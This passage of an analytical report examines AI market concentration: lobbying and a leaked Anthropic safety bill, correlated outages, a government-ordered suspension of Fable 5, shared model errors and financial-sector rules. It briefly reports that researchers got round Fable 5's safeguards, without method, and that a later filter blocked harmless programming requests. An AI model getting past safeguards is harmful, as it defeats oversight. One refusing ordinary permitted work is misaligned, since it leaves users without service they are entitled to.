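The companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group that favours light national rules over a patchwork of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than 100 million dollars in commitments. Its first backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Lonsdale. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

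Those opening sums favoured the opponents of strict rules by at least five to one. But after the November elections, the news site Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It did not think AI had decided many races, so the results are weak evidence of what the spending achieved.

The donations make it harder to describe the dispute as large firms against small ones. Lonsdale criticises people close to OpenAI and Anthropic for funding campaigns for stricter rules, but he helped fund a group campaigning for lighter ones. Brockman helped fund the same group and a year later signed a memo calling for limits on AI. He may have changed his mind or see no conflict between lighter state rules and a strict international limit.

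### Judging a rule by its content

A company's support for a safety law is weak evidence of its motives. Suppose a sincerely worried company would support a given law 80 per cent of the time, and a company that only wanted an advantage would support it 70 per cent of the time. After learning that a company supports the law, someone who had thought the two motives equally likely should raise the chance of sincerity only from 50 to 53 per cent.

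The specific clauses a company asks for are better evidence of its motives. Suppose a clause keeps out newcomers and does nothing for safety, and that a sincere company would ask for it 5 per cent of the time and a self-interested one 50 per cent. If the company was initially judged 50 per cent likely to be sincere, asking for the clause lowers that to 9 per cent. Lawmakers can remove the clause without settling the question of motive, because it would be harmful either way.

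A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which Politico published in October 2026, offers a chance to apply this test. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes most of its terms, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) gives its compute threshold:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft |
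|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | None required | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department |
| Power to stop a model | State could sue over harm or imminent danger | None | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries |
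| Government approval before release | No | No | No |

Sacks's case is strongest on the threshold. He wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he later said leading models use about 10²⁷ calculations, a hundred times the threshold. At the computing prices used earlier, a model at the threshold costs about $14 million to train and a leading one about $1.4 billion.

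How much harm this would do depends on what the duties cost. In the entry model, a 1 million dollar assessment would lower *N* + 1 by about 3 per cent among developers whose only other entry cost is a 14 million dollar training run. A 25 million dollar safety team would lower it by 40 per cent among those developers, but by less than 1 per cent among developers that spend 1.4 billion. According to an essay in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly stressed the need to spare smaller companies. Adding a revenue threshold like California's would spare them with little loss of safety, although it would also exempt a rich developer with no sales.

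A business in Sacks's "long tail" that fine-tunes an existing model typically uses a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ calculations. It would be covered only if the law also counted the computing that went into the original model, which neither SB 1047 nor the EU's guidelines do for small modifications.

The draft's rules on who may certify are too lax. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A company trying to burden its rivals would more likely have asked for expensive, officially licensed auditors. Licensing would make audits more reliable, but if only a few firms qualified, it could also leave AI developers with a concentrated audit market like the one large companies already face.

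The draft also does not restrict entry directly. No developer would need permission to train or release a model, and the government would have to meet a high standard in court to block one. Safety advocates objected to this and prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would make it easier to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This would save every developer the cost of complying with several regimes but remove the states' stricter rules. A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the clause on state laws.

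Apart from its low threshold, the draft looks more like an attempt to limit what governments can do to developers, including Anthropic, than an attempt to keep competitors out. Self-interest could also explain this, though not the kind Sacks describes.

The speed limit in Amodei's November plan could help or hurt competition, depending on who has to wait. Suppose developers produce a new generation of models every 180 days and the law adds a 75-day wait. If everyone waits, a developer 180 days behind stays behind. If only the most capable models trigger the wait, the follower gains up to 75 days per generation and could catch up after three. The second version would slow the frontier and reduce the leader's advantage, but it would also bring more companies to the frontier, where models are most dangerous.

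### Strong rules together with competition policy

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that governments should both regulate AI and keep its markets open. They think rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but will be "wholly incomplete", because governments never dealt with concentration in the search, cloud computing and data markets on which AI depends. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests and transparency, encourage competition and protect data.

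Ramzanali and Lenhart are sceptical of letting the industry supervise itself. Hassabis has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works as well as it does because it enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A version for AI would have no such laws or agency behind it. With so few frontier developers, each would also have far more influence in such a body than a single broker has in FINRA.

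Competition rules could help small firms in ways that an exemption from safety duties cannot. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models to startups and also compete with them. They propose barring providers from favoring their own applications on price, speed or service. The duty would fall on the providers, so startups would gain protection without new compliance costs. The rule would be hard to enforce because providers can have legitimate reasons for treating customers differently, such as the volume they buy.

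Incumbent developers would have reason to try to capture a powerful new agency. The Civil Aeronautics Board was an expert agency, and it was valuable to the established airlines because it decided who could fly which routes and at what fares. Congress ended that control with a 1978 law, and new airlines soon entered the market. An AI agency would have much less to offer an incumbent if it could inspect, fine and order changes, but could not decide who may train a model or what they may charge.

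## Outages, withdrawals and shared errors when many firms use one model

When many firms build on one model, a fault in it affects all of them at the same time. The service each firm gets may be no worse than before, but far more firms fail together.

### The size of the worst day

Suppose that 100 firms each lose their AI service on 1 per cent of days, or 3.65 days a year. If they all use one provider, all 100 stop together on those days. If they are instead divided equally among ten providers that fail independently, the chance that every provider works on a given day is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent. Some firms therefore stop on about 9.6 per cent of days, but usually only ten of them. Twenty or more stop on about 1.6 days a year, and thirty or more on about one day in 24 years. All 100 stop together on one day in 10²⁰.

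In both cases an average of one firm is out of service each day, so a firm choosing a provider has little reason to care how many others have chosen the same one. The public has more reason to care. If ten of 100 delivery companies stop, the other 90 can take over many of their orders, but if all 100 stop, nobody can. Suppose the damage, in arbitrary units, equals the square of the number of firms that stop. The average damage is then 100 units a day with one provider and 10.9 with ten.

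A large provider may be more reliable than a small one, because it can afford spare data centres and engineers on call all night. If the single provider failed on only 0.2 per cent of days, firms would lose a fifth as much service, but the average damage, at 20 units, would still be nearly twice the figure for ten providers.

Providers may also rent from the same cloud company. If a shared cloud causes half of each provider's failures, all 100 firms stop on 0.5 per cent of days, however many providers there are.

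| Arrangement | Days when some firms stop | Days when all 100 stop | Average firms out of service | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Ten independent providers | 9.6% | Practically never | 1 | 10.9 |
| Ten providers sharing a cloud | 5.4% | 0.5% | 1 | 55 |
| One provider, five times as reliable | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 20 |

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Little public evidence shows whether the largest AI providers are the most reliable. ComSoc Techblog's *Ookla* describes a study based on Downdetector, a website where users report faults. The study counts the days on which reports about a service exceeded ten times that service's daily median. Four AI apps had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* attributes 39 of the 51 days to Claude,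 seven to Gemini, three to Microsoft's Copilot and two to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had the most users and the fewest bad days, which is consistent with size improving reliability. But Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which probably kept its median low, so growth in users alone could push a day's reports over the limit. The study supports the claim that rapid growth strains a service more strongly than the claim that large providers are safer.

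Many outages are short but affect all of a provider's models. *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026) recorded 78 minutes of raised error rates across Anthropic's current models. The problem affected Anthropic's chatbot, its programming tool and the API that downstream firms build on. A firm using one Claude model as a backup for another would have had trouble with both.

Cloud failures affect a wider range of services. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services for about 15 hours. It affected Snapchat, Lloyds Bank, the British tax authority and the AI search company Perplexity, among many others. A month later, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach for about three hours. OpenAI and Anthropic train separate models, but a firm that used one as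 a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok had overlapping outages, and Gemini users also reported problems. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) points out that switching models does little good when several fail at once. Downdetector received more than 37,000 reports about ChatGPT at around 11 a.m. Eastern time and fewer than 1,500 by noon, according to National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*. In *Global AI Blackout*, Tiwari (2026) also counts more than 2,800 complaints in India. These numbers come mostly from people who chose to report a problem, so they are a poor guide to how many businesses had to stop work.

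Microsoft's cloud had problems in the same period, but nobody has confirmed a shared cause. Coincidence seems unlikely, because if three providers each failed independently in 1 per cent of hours, all three would fail in the same hour only about once in 114 years. One possible link is that users of a failed chatbot switch to another and overload it, so one provider's failure could cause the next even if they used separate clouds.

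### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also switch off a working model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defence against cyberattacks. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

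The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models running. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, though customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

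The disruption seems to have been mild for most customers. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, by the software vendor Cosmic, reports that the company's own system automatically sent Fable 5 requests to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, with no downtime. Few firms could have depended on a model that had been on sale for three days, although interest in it was growing quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers a service that routes companies' requests to many models, found that Fable 5 was already receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8.

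Customers did not abandon Anthropic either. Its share of spending on Vercel's service fell from 65 per cent in May to 61 per cent in June, roughly its April level. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* shows the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 per cent.

A blogger's *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) of OpenRouter's traffic finds a larger shift. Within two weeks, Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7 to 17.6 per cent, while the reported share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. The blogger's daily figures imply that GLM started with between 1 and 2 per cent, so its rise was smaller than reported. Z.ai also released a much better GLM model four days after the withdrawal, which customers might have tried anyway. The number of tokens that Anthropic's models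 processed fell by only about 5 per cent.

Most businesses could do without Fable 5. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the model accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the month after its return, and attributes this to its high price. The withdrawal was therefore an easy test of how well firms cope with losing a model. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have removed the obvious fallback and affected every business that pays the company. Firms that moved to Opus 4.8 experienced this on a smaller scale on 23 June, when Claude systems failed or returned blank responses around the world, according to the OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026).

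A second American provider protects a firm less against government orders than against technical faults, because both providers answer to the same government. That month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic also said that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the software flaws that had alarmed officials. If so, applying the same standard to every company would have meant withdrawing those models too.

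The episode especially unsettled European companies. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, that almost nobody had taken seriously the possibility of the United States cutting off access, and that no alternative was ready. Even so, 43 per cent of organisations surveyed by the cloud company CUDO Compute considered cost and performance more important than keeping control of their AI within their own country or region.

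Customers may also have new compliance work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. The cost of building such controls is largely fixed, so a small firm might find it cheaper to avoid the newest models.

Fable 5 also behaved differently after its return. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8, so a firm that used Fable 5 to find bugs got a less useful product under the same name.

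### The same mistake in many firms

A shared model can make the same mistake for every firm that uses it, even if it never goes offline. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. The firms choose in random order. A human assessor ranks the excellent applicant first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 20 per cent. An algorithm does better, with 55, 25 and 20 per cent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so one of them gets the excellent applicant 80 per cent of the time. If they use two independent human assessors, the first firm gets the excellent applicant 50 per cent of the time. When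 it doesn't, the second firm has a 65 per cent chance of preferring the excellent applicant to the other one who remains. One of the firms therefore gets the excellent applicant 82.5 per cent of the time, more often than with the algorithm, because the second assessor can correct the first one's mistake.

Each firm nevertheless has a reason to adopt the algorithm:

| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
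|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a human | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

The table gives this firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant. The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, but when both adopt it, each has a 40.0 per cent chance instead of 41.3 per cent. The loss is small in this example, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would be worth sharing.

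For applicants, the greater danger is that every employer rejects the same people. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. When five employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants, all five reject one good applicant in 100,000 if their errors are independent, and one in ten if they use the same model in the same way.

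*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites that work as evidence that sharing a foundation model worsens this kind of exclusion. The original results were more mixed. Sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people, but the effect of sharing a foundation model depended on how each developer had adapted it. Two firms that fine-tune the same model differently may therefore share fewer errors than one would expect given their common supplier.

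Conversely, firms with different suppliers may make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question has three wrong options, two models guessing among them would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A firm that uses two of the best models to check each other may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

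*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs.

However, much of that correlation could come from the way the study measures error, which is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Both models' errors contain the same outcome, so they tend to move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened and two forecasters picked numbers at random around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the correlation between their errors would be 0.86. The study also found signs that the models' training data included some of the answers. The result is weak evidence that the models share particular flaws.

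*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. For example, if two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, one might expect both to be wrong on 4 per cent. But if half the questions are easy and neither model misses them, each must miss 40 per cent of the hard ones. Both would then be wrong on 8 per cent of all questions, even without a common flaw.

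A rejected applicant is equally badly off whether the error comes from shared training data or a difficult case, but the remedies may differ. A model trained on different data may correct errors that come from the data, while a case that is hard for every model may need human review.

### What financial authorities do

Financial regulators have done more than most regulators to treat dependence on technology suppliers as a risk to the whole economy. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, named reliance on a few AI suppliers as a main vulnerability and warned that widespread use of similar models could make markets move together. In a survey of British financial firms the same year, three companies accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named and 44 per cent of the model providers.

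The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how to leave any supplier that supports an important function. European authorities use the registers to identify suppliers that are critical to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, names 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

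This leaves a gap if a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. The authorities can examine how Amazon would recover from a failure in its data centres, but Anthropic is responsible for the model's mistakes and for any decision to change or retire it.

The authorities can inspect a critical supplier, demand information from it and recommend changes. They can impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide revenue for up to six months. The total is at most about 0.5 per cent of a year's revenue. They cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms stop using the service, but if the supplier is truly critical, that could cause the kind of disruption the law is meant to prevent.

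Britain has a similar system, in which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. After the Amazon outage of October 2025 disrupted Lloyds, members of a parliamentary committee asked why the Treasury had not yet designated Amazon as critical.

These rules can raise smaller firms' fixed costs. A bank with 50 employees needs exit plans much as a large bank does, although the EU relaxes several duties for firms with fewer than ten employees. A small AI company that sells to banks must negotiate contract terms on inspection and exit, which a large cloud company can draft once for all its customers. Rules meant to limit the dangers of concentration could therefore push some banks towards the largest suppliers.

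### Second suppliers, open-weight fallbacks and portability

A second provider helps a great deal if its failures are independent of the first's. Two providers that each fail on 1 per cent of days would then both fail on the same day about once in 27 years. But the firm has to write and test its prompts for both models, monitor two services and decide when to switch.

Suppose a backup costs 50,000 dollars a year, and a firm without one loses all its revenue on days when its provider fails. The backup would save a firm with annual revenue of 2 million dollars about 20,000 a year, which is less than it costs. It would save a firm with revenue of 2 billion about 20 million. The backup pays for itself only above a revenue of about 5 million dollars, or about 10 million if half the failures come from a cloud that both providers use.

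Routing services such as OpenRouter and Vercel reduce a firm's cost of keeping a backup model, but the service becomes a single point of failure unless the firm can also reach the models directly.

Firms may also all need the same backup at once. If a provider that handles 40 per cent of all requests fails and its customers all switch, the remaining providers must handle two thirds more traffic. Some would probably slow down or turn customers away. Reserving capacity would solve this, but a firm has to pay for that capacity even if it never uses it.

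An open-weight model that a firm has already downloaded offers better protection against a withdrawal, but the firm still needs servers to run it on. A hosting company may rent from the same cloud as the failed provider, and a firm that keeps its own servers must pay for them while they sit idle. A government could also forbid some uses of the model, as the two House committee chairs have proposed for Chinese models.

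So far, firms that use open-weight models tend to be heavy spenders on AI already. Ramp found that 5.8 per cent of businesses that paid for AI in June 2026 used platforms that offer many models, including open-weight ones. Their median spending on AI was 248 dollars per employee, compared with 10.59 dollars for all businesses that pay for AI. Of the businesses using these platforms, 96.4 per cent also used OpenAI or Anthropic. They could have switched part of their work to another model in an emergency, though Ramp's data do not show whether any had prepared to do so.

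The very largest companies can go further and use their own models, which a start-up cannot do. Meta and Microsoft want their employees to stop using Claude as they try to rely less on outside AI, according to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026).

Governments could make switching easier by requiring providers to let customers take their data, histories and settings elsewhere. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers leave, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. Such rules help customers move their files but cannot make two models respond the same way to the same prompt. A firm that sells grading software, for instance, would still have to check that the new model grades fairly.

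The AI Act could make that check more expensive for high-risk products. A firm that wants approval for its product with two models might have to pay twice for much of the accuracy and robustness work, which is estimated to cost 10,733 euros. Regulators could reduce the cost by accepting one set of documents that covers both models and a tested procedure for switching between them.

These remedies do little about shared errors unless the models make different mistakes. Suppose that two models are each wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and a person reviews every case on which the models disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25 per cent of cases. If the second model is wrong in half the cases that the first gets wrong, both are wrong in 2.5 per cent. The reviewer never sees the cases in which both give the same wrong answer. A firm could estimate how common such errors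 are by having a person also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

### Regulation or economies of scale

Compliance costs cannot explain much of the dependence in 2026, because the EU's high-risk duties had not yet begun. The cloud and Cloudflare failures spread widely because many companies had found it cheaper to rent shared infrastructure than to build their own. Overlapping training data and similar methods are more plausible causes of shared errors than any law.

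The June withdrawal resulted directly from a government order rather than from a fixed compliance cost. It affected so many customers because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not tell who was a foreign national. A few days' notice, or an order limited to particular uses, might have prevented most of the disruption even with the same number of providers.

After December 2027, compliance costs could still increase the number of firms affected when one provider fails. Suppose the largest provider serves 40 of 100 firms, and the high-risk duties lead another five to start using it. Its failure would then stop 45 firms instead of 40. But if all the providers rent from the same cloud, a failure there would stop all 100 firms with or without the law.
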